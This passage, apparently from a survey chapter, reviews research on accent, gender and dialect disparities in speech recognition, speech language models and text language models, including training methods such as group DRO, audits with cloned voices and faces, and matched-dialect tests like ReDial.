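Bartelds and colleagues tested the method on five sets of six languages, with one hour of training speech per language. They fine-tuned two encoders, Meta's MMS and the similar XLS-R. The table shows some of the results as character error rates (CERs), in percent.

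| Languages and encoder | Worst language: ordinary | Worst: group DRO | Worst: CTC-DRO | Average: ordinary | Average: group DRO | Average: CTC-DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set 1, MMS | 60.8 | 86.6 | 56.8 | 23.4 | 30.5 | 22.9 |
| Set 3, XLS-R | 33.2 | 38.0 | 32.2 | 17.0 | 25.1 | 17.7 |
| Set 5, MMS | 90.0 | 62.2 | 57.5 | 26.0 | 29.2 | 24.3 |
| Set 5, XLS-R | 114.8 | 92.9 | 71.5 | 29.9 | 36.8 | 23.8 |

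Repeating two of the sets with more training data brought the total to 14 comparisons. CTC-DRO had the lowest error for the worst language in all 14 and the lowest average error in 13. Its largest improvement cut the error for Cantonese from 97.2% to 51.4%. Ordinary group DRO raised the average error in all 14 and raised the worst language's error in half of them.

A lower average error doesn't mean that every language improved. In set 5 with MMS, the error for Japanese fell by 32.5 points, but the average over the six languages fell by only 1.7. If the average counts each language equally, the error of the other five must have risen from about 13% to 18%. The set 5 recogniser also still got more than half of the Japanese characters wrong, which makes it of little use to Japanese speakers. The comparison slightly favours CTC-DRO on the worst language, because the researchers chose its settings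 by worst-language error on development data. With 18 languages instead of six, and equal data for each, the improvement for the worst language shrank to about 9%.

### Finding groups without labels

Group DRO needs a group label for every training recording, but companies often don't know how their users speak. *Toward Fairness in Speech Recognition* (Dheram, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) compared two ways of finding poorly served users of Amazon's voice assistant.

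The geographic method found ZIP codes where one census category made up at least 75% of the population, then kept those in the category for which the recogniser was least confident. These 431 ZIP codes contained 0.8% of users, whose WER was 41.7% higher than everyone else's. The automatic method used no labels. A neural network turned the start of each recording, where the user says the wake word, into a vector that describes the voice. The researchers averaged each speaker's vectors, grouped the speakers into 50 clusters of similar voices and selected the 10% of clusters for which the recogniser was least confident. Speakers in these clusters made up 10% of users and had a WER 65% higher than the rest.

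The two results come from different datasets, and choosing voices by the recogniser's confidence will almost certainly select a group with more errors. Dheram and colleagues did not analyse who was in the automatically chosen group. Its members may share an accent, but they may also be children or people with noisy kitchens, who would need different remedies.

The researchers tried to reduce the gap only for the ZIP-code group. They added machine-transcribed recordings from those areas until the group made up 9% of the training data. Separately, they gave the recogniser an extra input indicating whether the speaker belonged to the group.

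| Training | WER gap (%) | Change in the group's WER (%) | Change in other users' WER (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 56.3 | | |
| More recordings from the group | 46.2 | −5.0 | +1.6 |
| Group membership as input | 38.5 | −10.0 | +1.6 |
| Both | 40.0 | −9.0 | +1.6 |

The gap narrowed mostly because the model made fewer errors for the group, and slightly because it made more for everyone else. Combining the two methods did not help, probably because a ZIP code is a poor guide to how someone speaks. A classifier trained to recognise the group by sound assigned only 40% of the added recordings to the group.

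Human transcribers also found these users harder to understand. When three people transcribed the same recording, all three disagreed with each other in 26.2% of cases for the ZIP-code group and 16.9% for other users. Unreliable transcripts are a risk for any method that gives more weight to groups the model recognizes poorly. Wrong transcripts also raise a group's loss, so group DRO may train harder on those mistakes.

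Privacy rules can prevent even this kind of search. *Improving Fairness and Robustness in End-to-End Speech Recognition through unsupervised clustering* (2023) could not use ZIP codes or extract voice vectors from assistant recordings, so it had to look for clusters by other means.

### Removing accent from the encoder

Adversarial training tries to make the encoder's output the same for every accent. A small classifier learns to identify the accent from that output, while the encoder learns to support transcription and defeat the classifier:

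$$\min_{\text{encoder, decoder}} \; L_{\text{transcript}} - \lambda L_{\text{accent}}, \qquad \min_{\text{classifier}} \; L_{\text{accent}}$$

In practice, developers train the encoder and classifier together and reverse the sign of the classifier's gradient before it reaches the encoder. The constant $\lambda$ sets how much transcription quality can be lost to make the accent harder to detect.

The method makes sense if accent is a distraction, but a recogniser sometimes needs information about accent. If the encoder removes information about whether a speaker pronounces "pin" and "pen" alike, the decoder is less able to determine when to rely on context. Lin and colleagues warn that simple attempts to remove sensitive traits from speech often harm performance on the task itself.

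Removing accent information completely would also affect vocabulary. If the encoder's output had the same distribution for every accent, the transcripts would too. People in Newcastle say "bairn" more often than other English speakers do, but the word could not appear more often in their transcripts. Partial removal should do less damage, though no study appears to have measured how many word errors it causes. Dheram and colleagues got their best result by giving the recogniser the speaker's group as an input instead of removing that information.

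### Adapting to a speaker or a single recording

The most direct way to adapt a model is to train it further on one person's recordings. In Google's work on disordered speech, models adapted to each speaker still did better than the general recogniser trained on such speech. But each person must first record phrases with known transcripts, which is hard for people who find speaking tiring.

Test-time adaptation adjusts the model to each recording as it arrives, without needing a transcript. Older methods do this by making the model more confident in its output, which makes the transcription worse when the model is confidently wrong. *Boosting ASR Robustness via Test-Time Reinforcement Learning with Audio-Text Semantic Rewards* (Fang, Xie and Liu, 2026) tested one such method, SUTA, on the 100 noisy recordings on which the smallest version of Whisper was most confident. SUTA raised the WER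 from 83.6% to 122.4%.

Their own method takes its feedback from a separate model, CLAP, which scores how well a text matches a sound. They put four adjustable vectors in front of the decoder's input and sample four candidate transcripts. CLAP gives each candidate $y_i$ a reward $r_i$, and the update follows the gradient

$$\nabla \mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (r_i - \bar{r})\,\nabla \log P(y_i)$$

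where $\bar{r}$ is the average reward. Candidates with above-average rewards become more probable and the others less so. Whisper then transcribes the recording again, and the program restores the original weights before the next one. On the 100 confident recordings, this lowered the WER to 45.2%.

Across eight kinds of background noise, the average word error rate fell from 32.7% to 28.6%, adding about 0.7 seconds per recording. The gains for non-native English speakers varied widely by first language.

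| First language | Original WER (%) | Adapted WER (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Korean | 13.4 | 13.8 |
| Hindi | 14.6 | 14.2 |
| Mandarin | 28.0 | 25.1 |
| Arabic | 32.7 | 22.9 |
| Spanish | 42.6 | 39.4 |
| Vietnamese | 61.2 | 53.8 |

The groups with the highest error rates mostly gained the most, although more than half of the Vietnamese speakers' words were still wrong. CLAP's scores are a rough guide to accuracy; their rank correlation with WER is −0.43. Fang, Xie and Liu tested only small versions of Whisper, and larger ones make fewer of the errors that this method corrects. The weights return to their original values each time, so the model learns nothing lasting about a speaker.

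### Pruning after training

Developers often shrink a finished model to make it cheaper to run, and this can change the gaps in error rate between groups even if the training objective stays the same. Kolluri, Kampouridis and Shekhar (2026), in *Pruning for Efficiency, Paying in Fairness*, studied recognisers that connect a Whisper encoder to a language model. They removed the encoder's top layers two at a time and retrained the connecting network after each step. The table gives WERs in percent on Fair-Speech for the largest encoder, which has 32 layers.

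| Layers removed | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All speakers | 21.6 | 21.1 | 25.2 | 32.0 | 37.6 |
| Black speakers | 27.2 | 28.1 | 34.3 | 42.8 | 51.0 |
| White speakers | 20.6 | 20.1 | 22.7 | 28.4 | 31.7 |
| Asian speakers | 13.7 | 13.1 | 16.3 | 22.2 | 26.5 |

Removing two of the model's 32 layers slightly improved the overall WER but made it worse for Black speakers, the group with the highest WER. A developer who compared only the averages would choose the smaller model.

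But the changes at this first step are small. Kolluri and colleagues call the 0.9-point increase for Black speakers significant, but their test resampled recordings rather than speakers, and they trained each version only once. In the experiment by Ginjala and colleagues described earlier, changing only the random seed shifted a similar system's WER for Black speakers by up to 4.7 points.

The trend over eight layers is more convincing. The gap between Black and Asian speakers grew from 13.5 to 24.5 points, although the ratio stayed near 2 because recognition got much worse for both groups. Black speakers fell further behind white speakers by both measures, with the ratio rising from 1.3 to 1.6.

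Kolluri and colleagues then tried to recover accuracy with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves a weight matrix $W$ unchanged and learns a small correction $BA$ to add to it. For a matrix of 2,048 by 2,048 and a rank of 16, LoRA trains about 66,000 numbers instead of 4.2 million. It lowered the overall WER of the unpruned system from 21.6% to 17.7%, but the WER ratio between Black and Asian speakers rose from 1.99 to 2.20. With ten layers removed, LoRA recovered 8.0 points for Asian speakers and only 3.3 for Black speakers.

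The pattern was weaker on Common Voice, which had also supplied the training data. The WER for Indian and South Asian accents was 1.3 to 1.5 times the WER for US accents at every step, and the ratio did not grow as more layers were removed. Pruning may therefore harm a group more when its recordings differ from the training data in more than accent.

### Comparison with ordinary training

Any of these methods has to beat ordinary training tuned with equal care, and many have not done so. In WILDS, Koh and colleagues collected ten datasets with realistic shifts, from tumour images to product reviews. Ordinary models did substantially worse on the shifted data, and methods designed for such shifts did not close the gap. DomainBed (2021), a benchmark by Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, tested models on kinds of images absent from their training data. *A Controlled Evaluation of Curvature Inspired Scalar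 Feature Scaling for Domain Generalization* (2026) cites it as showing that many claimed gains can disappear when researchers choose and test all models the same way.

A larger comparison found more mixed results. In *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, Dong, Li and colleagues (2026) trained 7,402 networks on combinations of video, sound and other signals, and searched for good settings in the same way for every method. They conclude that specialised methods offer only marginal improvements. Their results for judging sentiment support this, with 66.6% accuracy for the best method and 65.6% for ordinary training. Their results for detecting motor faults support it less well, since the figures were 78.2% and 69.9%. An adversarial method with gradient reversal beat ordinary training in all ten of their main comparisons, by 0.5 to 4.1 points.

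Developers have trouble knowing which method to pick. One method came first in several of the tests on kitchen videos but last on motor faults, where it did worse than ordinary training. Training on data from the new conditions helped far more than any of these methods, reaching 99.9% accuracy on motor faults.

None of those tests involved transcription. In *Towards Fair ASR For Second Language Speakers Using Fairness Prompted Finetuning*, Swain, Maji and colleagues (2025) compared training objectives on 40 hours of conversations in 26 English accents. They fine-tuned Whisper and Meta's SeamlessM4T with ordinary training, group DRO, two other objectives and a combination of all four. Each cell gives the average WER across accents, then the gap in points between the best and worst accents.

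| Model | No fine-tuning | Ordinary | Group DRO | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper large | 58.3 / 114.0 | 26.7 / 30.1 | 33.3 / 37.6 | 24.1 / 30.8 |
| Whisper medium | 61.1 / 92.6 | 31.8 / 47.6 | 38.2 / 48.3 | 28.2 / 35.3 |
| SeamlessM4T large | 65.3 / 52.7 | 29.4 / 43.3 | 28.1 / 36.0 | 27.1 / 37.6 |
| SeamlessM4T medium | 67.2 / 42.5 | 40.5 / 50.8 | 26.8 / 38.2 | 29.0 / 29.0 |

In Swain and colleagues' tests of Whisper, ordinary training had a lower average WER than group DRO at all five model sizes. Group DRO did better for SeamlessM4T at both sizes, and by a wide margin in the medium version. The Whisper results contradict their claim that the fairness objectives consistently improve on ordinary training.

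In most rows, fine-tuning on accented speech brings the largest improvement, whatever the objective. Part of that improvement may have little to do with accents. A gap of 114 points means that at least one accent had a WER above 100%. The original Whisper probably repeated itself in loops or invented text, and fine-tuning may have stopped that. The combination then lowered Whisper large's average WER by another 2.6 points but did not narrow the gap between accents.

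## Accent and identity effects in voice and multimodal models

Better training can reduce recognition errors, but a voice assistant can treat people differently even when it gets every word right. Older assistants turned speech into text and gave only the text to a language model, while speech language models take the audio directly. *The Model Hears You*, by He, Qi and colleagues, points out that this keeps details a transcript would lose, such as intonation, but also risks models misusing cues about who is speaking.

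A person's voice can affect an answer in two ways. The model may misrecognize the words, so someone who asks about a pen gets an answer about a pin. Or it may recognize the words correctly and still give a vaguer answer, a lower mark or a more stereotyped suggestion because of how the person sounds. Training on more accented speech should reduce recognition errors, but it won't necessarily change how a model responds to an accent when it gets the words right.

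### Same words in different voices

To measure either effect, researchers give a model the same words in different voices, so any systematic difference in the answers must come from the sound. To find out whether misheard words are responsible, they also need a transcript-only control, in which the model transcribes each recording and then answers the same question from the transcript alone. If the difference between groups remains, the misheard words explain it; otherwise, something else in the audio does.

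In a hypothetical test, a model answers 94% of spoken questions correctly for one accent and 88% for another. When it works from its own transcripts of the same questions, it scores 95% and 91%. The gap between accents is 6 points with audio and 4 with transcripts, so misheard words account for 4 of the 6 points and the voice itself for the other 2.

This split is only approximate, because a model's answer may draw on words that its transcript omits. Phi-4, for example, left speakers' opening thanks out of its transcripts of parliamentary speeches but often included them in translations. Answers can also differ between two recordings of the same sentence in the same voice, so a test needs repeat recordings to measure normal variation.

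### Two closed models and four accents

In *When Entanglement Lower-Bounds Disparity*, Shamsaie and Modarressi (2026) tested two speech-to-speech models whose internals are not public, OpenAI's gpt-realtime-2 and Google's gemini-3.1-flash-live. They used a Google speech synthesiser to read 120 short texts aloud in 24 voices, one for each combination of two genders, three age bands and four accents. Each voice read every text in four speaking styles, so each model received 11,520 recordings. Every text came with a comprehension question, and a program compared the model's answer with the correct one.

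| Accent | gpt-realtime-2, correct answers (%) | gemini-3.1-flash-live, correct answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| General American | 93.8 | 94.6 |
| Indian | 91.2 | 92.5 |
| Spanish | 89.6 | 91.2 |
| Mandarin | 88.1 | 89.8 |

OpenAI's and Google's models both gave about 1.9 times as many wrong answers for Mandarin-accented voices as for General American ones. Accuracy also differed between age bands, by 3.2 points for OpenAI's model and 2.5 for Google's. The accent gaps are much larger than chance would produce, even in a test that reassigns whole voices to groups instead of treating every recording as independent.

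Mishearing is the most natural explanation, since the right answer to a comprehension question depends on the words. But the audit had no transcript-only control, so it can't rule out that the models understood the words and answered less carefully. The researchers had checked the recordings with a speech recogniser and replaced the 3.1% in which it got more than 5% of the words wrong. The remaining recordings were clear enough for that recogniser, but not necessarily for the two models.

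Shamsaie and Modarressi also compared the models' whole responses. After they subtracted the normal variation between repeats, changing the voice altered the responses of OpenAI's model 23% as much as changing the text did, and those of Google's model 19% as much. Their measure includes the pitch, loudness and speed of the spoken reply, so a model that gave everyone the same information but varied its tone slightly between speakers would also score above zero.

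### A lower bound on disparity

The same paper gives a mathematical reason to expect such differences. An encoder turns each recording into a vector. Changing the text moves this vector in some directions, and changing the voice moves it in others. If these directions overlap, a program that reads the text from the vector also picks up part of the voice. Shamsaie and Modarressi take the eight most important directions of each kind and measure the overlap, which they call leakage, from the angles $\theta_i$ between the two sets:

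$$\Lambda = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\cos^2\theta_i$$

Here $m = 8$. The leakage is 0 if the two sets are perpendicular and 1 if they coincide.

Now take a linear probe, which multiplies each entry of the vector by a weight and adds up the results. Its disparity $D$ is the difference between its average outputs for two groups of speakers. Averaged over many probes and many possible differences between groups, the squared disparity satisfies

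$$\overline{D^2} \;\geq\; \rho^2\,\frac{\delta^2}{m}\,\Lambda$$

where $\delta$ is the distance between the two groups' average vectors and $\rho^2$ is the share of the probe's squared weights that lies in the text directions.

With one direction of each kind, if two groups lie $\delta$ apart along the voice direction, a probe along the text direction measures a difference of $\delta\cos\theta$, whose square is $\delta^2\Lambda$. With eight directions, a random probe and a random group difference are less likely to align, so the typical squared difference is also divided by $m = 8$. The encoder of Whisper large-v3 has a leakage of $\Lambda = 0.51$, so a probe that uses only text directions has a typical disparity of $\delta\sqrt{0.51/8}$, or about a quarter of the distance between the groups.

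The bound relies on several assumptions:

- The vector is a sum of uncorrelated contributions from text, voice, speaking style and noise.
- The groups differ only in voice and say the same texts in the same styles.
- The group difference points in a random direction among the voice directions, and so does the probe's text part among the text directions.

Synthetic speech can satisfy the second assumption by design, but the others are idealisations. A trained model is neither linear nor random, and it could learn to use text directions that avoid the difference between two particular groups. A probe's average output can also shift without causing any wrong answers. The bound therefore makes accent gaps plausible in systems whose encoders mix words and voice, but it doesn't show that either closed model had to have one, and outsiders can't measure the leakage in those models.

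Across ten open encoders, leakage and measured disparity had a correlation of 0.93. Shamsaie and Modarressi present this as an empirical finding, but if they drew the probes and group differences as the theorem prescribes, the two quantities would be closely related by construction. A more independent comparison uses the accent gap, their measure of how much each encoder's separation of different texts varies between accents. Its correlation with leakage, calculated from their published values, is about 0.94. However, ten encoders from a few families are a small sample, and the ones trained mainly for transcription have both high leakage and large gaps, so something else about their training could explain the correlation.

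ORCA, a small added network, is designed to reduce leakage directly. It learns to keep text, voice and style in separate directions, whereas adversarial training tries to delete information about the speaker. On real English recordings with many accents, ORCA lowered the word error rate of a simple recogniser built on the WavLM encoder from 28.7% to 23.5% for the worst group and from 16.1% to 14.9% for the best. The gap fell from 12.6 to 8.6 points without making any group worse. A version without the leakage penalty still reduced the gap to 10.4 points, so more than half of that reduction came from other parts of the training.

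### Open-ended answers and multiple-choice questions

*VIBE* (Lin, Hirota and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models draw conclusions about a speaker, which comprehension questions don't measure. It gave 12 models recordings of real people and asked them to complete open-ended tasks, which were to suggest hobbies, write a story, profile a customer in a luxury shop, cast an actor and assess a job candidate. The recordings for gender came from 91 actors who all spoke the same 12 sentences. Those for accent came from 406 second-language speakers, with six first languages between them, who all read the same paragraph.

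A language model extracted attributes such as occupation or hobby from each answer, and a human checker agreed with 97% of a sample. With two groups, the bias score for an attribute is

$$100 \times \frac{1}{2}\sum_v \left|P_{\text{women}}(v) - P_{\text{men}}(v)\right|$$

where $P(v)$ is how often a group received the value $v$. If a model suggested cooking to 60% of women and 40% of men and hiking to everyone else, the score would be 20. For accents, the score averages each group's distance from the mean of all six groups and rescales it to the same range. The table gives the average scores and the number of models, out of 12, with a statistically significant effect.

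| Task | Gender, average score | Gender, models with an effect | Accent, average score | Accent, models with an effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suggesting hobbies | 14.0 | 12 | 12.3 | 6 |
| Writing a story | 12.1 | 12 | 9.9 | 6 |
| Profiling a shopper | 10.6 | 12 | 11.7 | 3 |
| Casting an actor | 6.1 | 12 | 8.3 | 3 |
| Assessing a candidate | 1.9 | 5 | 2.3 | 1 |

The evidence for a gender effect is much stronger than the similar averages suggest. The score would be above zero even without bias, because two identical groups would differ slightly in a finite sample. One model's accent score of 16.4 for hobbies was not significant, while another model's score of 5.6 was.

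The largest score was 46, for the hobbies that the model DeSTA suggested to men and women. It suggested cooking or yoga more often to women, and hiking or martial arts more often to men. With two groups, a score of 46 means that the distributions overlap by 54%, although Lin, Hirota and colleagues describe such a score as meaning that they barely overlap. The prompt also told the models to use "the implicit context from the audio", which is close to an instruction to guess from the voice and makes the stereotyped suggestions less surprising.

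Misheard words are very unlikely to explain why women got suggestions for yoga and men got suggestions for martial arts. They are a more plausible explanation for the differences between accents, because mishearing a paragraph could lead to different hobby suggestions, and the study had no transcript-only control.

Most models gave nearly every job candidate medium competence and average pay. Giving everyone the same assessment results in a low bias score, but it is useless for choosing among candidates. Differences between groups could appear if developers made the assessments more specific. The low bias scores therefore offer little reassurance about hiring, where a biased answer could do the most damage.

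Multiple-choice tests show weaker effects of speaker identity. *Bias in the Ear of the Listener* (2026) reports results for nine models on spoken questions that varied in language, accent, voice and the order of the answer options. The models were relatively robust to the speaker's demographic traits but highly sensitive to language and option order. This is compatible with the open-ended results, because assumptions about the speaker have less bearing on a question with one right answer than on a request for a story or a hobby.

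Results for a single model can also differ between tests. In *VoiceBBQ* (2025), a spoken version of a test of social stereotypes, Qwen2-Audio's bias scores hardly changed with the speaker's gender or accent, while LLaMA-Omni's did change. But in the test by Lin, Hirota and colleagues, Qwen2-Audio had the highest gender score of all 12 models for stories, at 38.

### A null result from a model judge

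In *The Voice Behind the Words*, Bokkahalli Satish, Minixhofer and colleagues (2026) looked for differences in how helpful models' answers were. They cloned the voices of 12 people, a man and a woman for each of six English accents, and had each voice ask the same 40 questions with and without hesitations. Three models, LFM2-Audio, OmniVinci and Qwen3-Omni, gave 2,880 answers in total.

The models also had to transcribe recordings, as a check for mishearing. OmniVinci had a word error rate of 5.8% for Eastern European voices and 8.0% for American ones, and Qwen3-Omni had 5.8% and 6.2%, so neither made more errors on the Eastern European accent. LFM2-Audio's error rates ranged from 15% to 116%, partly because it sometimes answered the question instead of transcribing it, so they are little help in judging whether it misheard.

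Gemini 3 Flash then judged the written answers without any information about the voices. The judge used three methods, and they gave different results:

- It rated each answer from 1 to 5. Helpfulness did not differ significantly between accents overall (p = 0.33).
- It compared answers to the same question in pairs. Answers to Eastern European voices won 142 comparisons and lost 192, with the rest tied (p = 0.007).
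- It picked the best and worst of the six answers to each question. No accent differed significantly from American English (all p > 0.37).

The significant result from the pairwise comparisons is weaker evidence than its p-value suggests, because the researchers tested the accent with the lowest win rate among the six. The 334 wins and losses are also not independent, since each answer appeared in several comparisons.

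For the best and worst answers, they used a Plackett–Luce model, which gives each accent $a$ a worth $\pi_a$ such that the probability of its answer being the best in a set $S$ is

$$P(a \text{ is best in } S) = \frac{\pi_a}{\sum_{b \in S}\pi_b}$$

If all six accents received equally good answers, each would have a worth of 1/6, or 0.167. The judge's choices gave values between 0.151 and 0.184.

The differences were larger when people did a similar task. Eighteen participants read four answers at a time and chose the most and least helpful. Their choices gave a worth of 0.202 for American English, 0.126 for Chinese and 0.114 for Eastern European voices. The Chinese and Eastern European values were significantly lower than the American one. At these values, readers would prefer the answer to the American voice over the answer to the Eastern European voice about 64% of the time. The results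 do not simply favour native accents, since Indian English had the highest worth, at 0.249, and Southern British English had 0.152.

Bokkahalli Satish and colleagues conclude that the model judge detects the direction of the bias but underestimates its size. Given the same sets of answers, people and the judge chose the same worst answer in 61% of cases, compared with 25% by chance. This agreement partly supports their conclusion, but it is based on only 44 sets. The 420 human choices came from only 18 people, so treating the choices as independent makes the differences look more certain than they are.

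It is also unclear how much of this is due to accent. Each accent had one man and one woman, so a reaction to something peculiar about the Eastern European woman's voice would produce the same pattern as a reaction to her accent. The judge gave a rating of 1 or 2 to 41.7% of the answers to her voice, compared with 25.0% for the Southern British woman's. These low-rated answers were mostly generic and short rather than rude, and all but four of the 879 came from OmniVinci and LFM2-Audio. LFM2-Audio, the model for which mishearing remains a possible cause, also had a wide spread between accents, 0.59 points compared with 0.14 for Qwen3-Omni. Giving the models the questions as text would have helped settle the matter.

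### Synthetic voices and automatic judges

A synthesiser can make every voice say the same words, but it may not reproduce the accent faithfully. In the study of cloned voices, the three models guessed that 171 of 180 recordings had an American accent. The models may be bad at naming accents even if accents influence their answers. But Whisper small also had nearly the same word error rate for all six accents, between 10.8% and 11.5%, whereas its rates for real speakers in Common Voice differed by a factor of three. The cloning may have removed much of what makes the accents hard to transcribe.

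The researchers also checked sound quality with UTMOS, a program that predicts how natural people would find a recording, and found no significant differences between accents. *How Should We Evaluate Naturalness for Synthetic Speech with a Foreign Accent?* (2026) reports that UTMOS tended to give Japanese speakers of English lower scores the less proficient they were, even though all the recordings were of real people. Equal scores for cloned voices could therefore mean that the sound quality was equal or that the accents had become weak. If the accents had become weak, the null results would be little evidence of how models treat people with strong accents.

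*Bias in the Ear of the Listener* found that voices cloned from real speakers produced bias patterns closely matching those from ordinary synthetic speech. Changing the speed of the recordings had a noticeably larger effect than changing their loudness, so a test should also check whether its accent groups speak at different speeds. Shamsaie and Modarressi repeated their encoder measurements on 60 hours of real conversations and got almost the same ranking of the ten encoders, but they tested the two closed models only on synthetic speech. OpenAI's model showed a similar gap, so the result is unlikely to come only from pairing Google's model with Google's synthesiser. But if the synthesiser rendered the Mandarin accent unclearly, both models would perform worse on it.

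Real recordings avoid artificial accents but add differences between speakers, microphones and rooms. These differences partly average out across 406 speakers, but not across two speakers per accent.

Automatic judges add their own uncertainty. A text-only judge can't react to an accent, but it may miss differences that people notice, as the best-and-worst test suggests. A judge that listens to audio could react to the voice itself. *Louder, Longer, Livelier* (2026) audits six such judges of speech quality by changing loudness, content or emotional delivery one at a time. Richer content also makes a recording longer, so the audit includes versions lengthened only with silence or repeated speech. Researchers who use audio judges to compare accents need similar controls for speed and length.

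### Adding the speaker's face

Some models also receive video, which should help when the audio is poor because lip movements give information about the words. In *Your Multimodal Speech Model Says I Have a Face for Radio*, Nachesa and Niculae (2026) tested whether the speaker's appearance affects the transcript. They made videos pairing the same audio with different faces and measured how the word error rate changed. The models were mWhisper-Flamingo, a version of Whisper that also uses video of the lips, and several versions of Google's Gemini.

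Accuracy differed by the self-reported gender and ethnicity of the people in the videos, and by combinations of the two. The largest drop in accuracy was 4.05 points of word error rate (WER), which would nearly double the errors of a system with a 5% error rate. This was the maximum over many comparisons, so most differences were smaller. The audio was identical, so accent, wording and microphones can't have caused the differences.

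Bayes' rule shows how an extra input can do harm. For words $W$, audio $X$ and video $V$,

$$P(W \mid X, V) \propto P(W \mid X)\,P(V \mid W, X)$$

The second factor should favour words that fit the lip movements, regardless of whose lips they are. A trained model only approximates this factor. If the approximation is worse for faces that were scarce in the training data, the video can outweigh correct evidence from the audio. This mechanism is possible, but Nachesa and Niculae did not demonstrate it.

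Adding video to speech recognition could lower the average error rate but raise it for some groups. Comparing each group's error rate with and without video would show whether this happens, and the system could then ignore the video when it doesn't help.

A face can also change how a model judges speech. In *Visual Interference in Speech Evaluation*, Kim, Yoo and colleagues paired recordings of native speakers with different visual personas and had models rate the speakers' proficiency. The effect differed between the English and Korean contexts. A better recogniser would not fix such a bias, because the words and pronunciation are the same for every face.

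It may be safer to withhold the image for this kind of task. He and colleagues argue that developers should consider the principle of least privilege, which in computer security means giving a program only the access it needs. A model that rates pronunciation needs the audio but not the face, and one that grades the content of an interview answer needs only the words. But a transcript includes any errors the recogniser made, so an applicant's accent can still lower their marks indirectly if the recogniser gets their words wrong.

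## What carries over to evaluating text language models

A transcript hides a speaker's accent but keeps their grammar and word choice, and a language model can react to both. The same is true when people type to a chatbot the way they talk. Four practices from speech recognition should help in testing language models: reporting results by group, holding the content fixed while varying the dialect, keeping test data private or newer than the model, and measuring the consequences of errors as well as average accuracy.

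### The same problem in two dialects

The closest text counterpart to the speech tests is ReDial, from *Assessing Dialect Fairness and Robustness of Large Language Models in Reasoning Tasks* (2024). Lin, Mao and colleagues took 1,216 problems in programming, arithmetic, logic and planning from seven public benchmarks and hired 13 speakers of African American English to rewrite them in their dialect without changing the numbers or conditions. Other speakers of the dialect checked that the rewrites sounded natural, and people who don't speak it checked that nothing essential was missing. Every problem has a known answer, so scoring doesn't require subjective judgment.

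In *The Dialect Tax*, Yang (2026) corrected and reformatted the problems and tested newer models on them. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for some models from both studies. "Step by step" means the prompt asks the model to reason before answering.

| Model | Study | Standard English | African American English |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, direct answer | 2024 | 83.2 | 71.6 |
| GPT-4o, step by step | 2024 | 82.6 | 78.4 |
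| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, direct answer | 2024 | 86.5 | 81.0 |
| o1 (always reasons first) | 2024 | 89.2 | 86.6 |
| GPT-5.5, direct answer | 2026 | 63.3 | 59.6 |
| GPT-5.5, step by step | 2026 | 91.1 | 88.0 |
| Llama 3 8B, step by step | 2026 | 55.9 | 50.2 |

In the 2024 study, the average score of 13 models answering directly fell from 59.7% to 52.9% on African American English. All eight models in the 2026 study also did worse on it, with either kind of prompt. GPT-5.5's gap was only 3.1 points, but its share of wrong answers rose by about a third, from 8.9% to 12.0%. The two studies used different versions of the problems, so the smaller gaps in 2026 don't prove that models have improved.

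Breaking results down by task can matter as much as breaking them down by group. When GPT-4o answered directly, it solved 78.3% of the 240 planning problems in standard English and 31.2% in African American English. Across all tasks, it solved 141 fewer problems in African American English, and about 113 of those were planning problems. When the model reasoned step by step, the planning gap shrank to 10 points. GPT-4o's large overall gap therefore comes mostly from planning problems that it answered directly.

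Memorisation could also produce a gap, because the original problems were public and a model may have seen them in training in standard English but not in dialect. Yang's controls suggest that this is at most part of the explanation. In nine smaller models, African American English lowered accuracy by 3.1 points, while random changes to letters and translation into other languages lowered it by at most 1.2, even though a French translation is further from the memorised wording than the dialect version is. Lin, Mao and colleagues added spelling mistakes to the standard problems until the text was as hard for a model to predict as the dialect version, and two of the larger models still did worse on the dialect.

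### When the content is not quite fixed

Human rewriting is expensive, so Pan, Choi and colleagues used a program that applies grammatical rules, such as turning "She is always studying" into "She always studying" (*Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks*, 2025). They tested six dialects and found that models were less accurate in nearly all cases. Three rules, including dropping "is", could each explain at least 45% of the loss on the questions they affected, which gives developers specific grammatical patterns to work on.

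Some of the gaps are smaller than they look. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, GPT-4o mini got 71.5% right in standard English and 65.4% in Chicano English. But the first figure covers 11,672 questions, and the second covers only the 6,772 that the program had changed. When the model got a question in the smaller set right in standard English, it also got the Chicano English version right 95.2% of the time. Its standard English score on that set is therefore at most 65.4/0.952, or 68.7%, so the gap is at most 3.3 points, about half of the apparent 6.1.

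Pan and colleagues focus on questions that the model answered correctly in standard English, which leaves out those it got right only in the dialect. On MMLU, GPT-4o mini's gap between standard and African American English is 7.7 points by this measure and 2.3 by ordinary accuracy. Any rewording, even into different standard English, makes a model lose some correct answers and gain others, so a test should count both.

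Translation can alter the meaning too, and *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) describes a check for this. A language model translated 17,479 tweets into standard English and back, and other models labelled each version as positive, negative or neutral. Gemma 3 gave the original and the standard version the same label for 84.9% of all tweets, and for 86.6% of the tweets that kept their label after the round trip and whose final version native speakers found natural. Bad translations therefore seem to explain little of Gemma 3's inconsistency.

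### Judging the writer

As with voices, a model can get every answer right and still describe the writer less favourably, which a test like ReDial can't detect.

*Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) adapted the matched guise method, in which listeners judge speakers from recordings in different dialects. The study gave 12 language models tweets in African American or standard English and measured which adjectives the models associated with the writers. One tweet begins "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", and its counterpart begins "I am so happy". The prompts did not mention race.

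GPT-4's strongest associations with the dialect were suspicious, aggressive, loud, rude and ignorant. When the prompt named African Americans directly, its strongest associations were passionate, intelligent, ambitious, artistic and brilliant. Across the models, the hidden associations with the dialect most resembled the stereotypes that Americans had expressed in a 1933 survey. In hypothetical cases, models also gave speakers of the dialect less prestigious jobs and were more likely to convict them or sentence them to death. An evaluation that only asked models about race would have missed both the hidden associations and their effect on these decisions.

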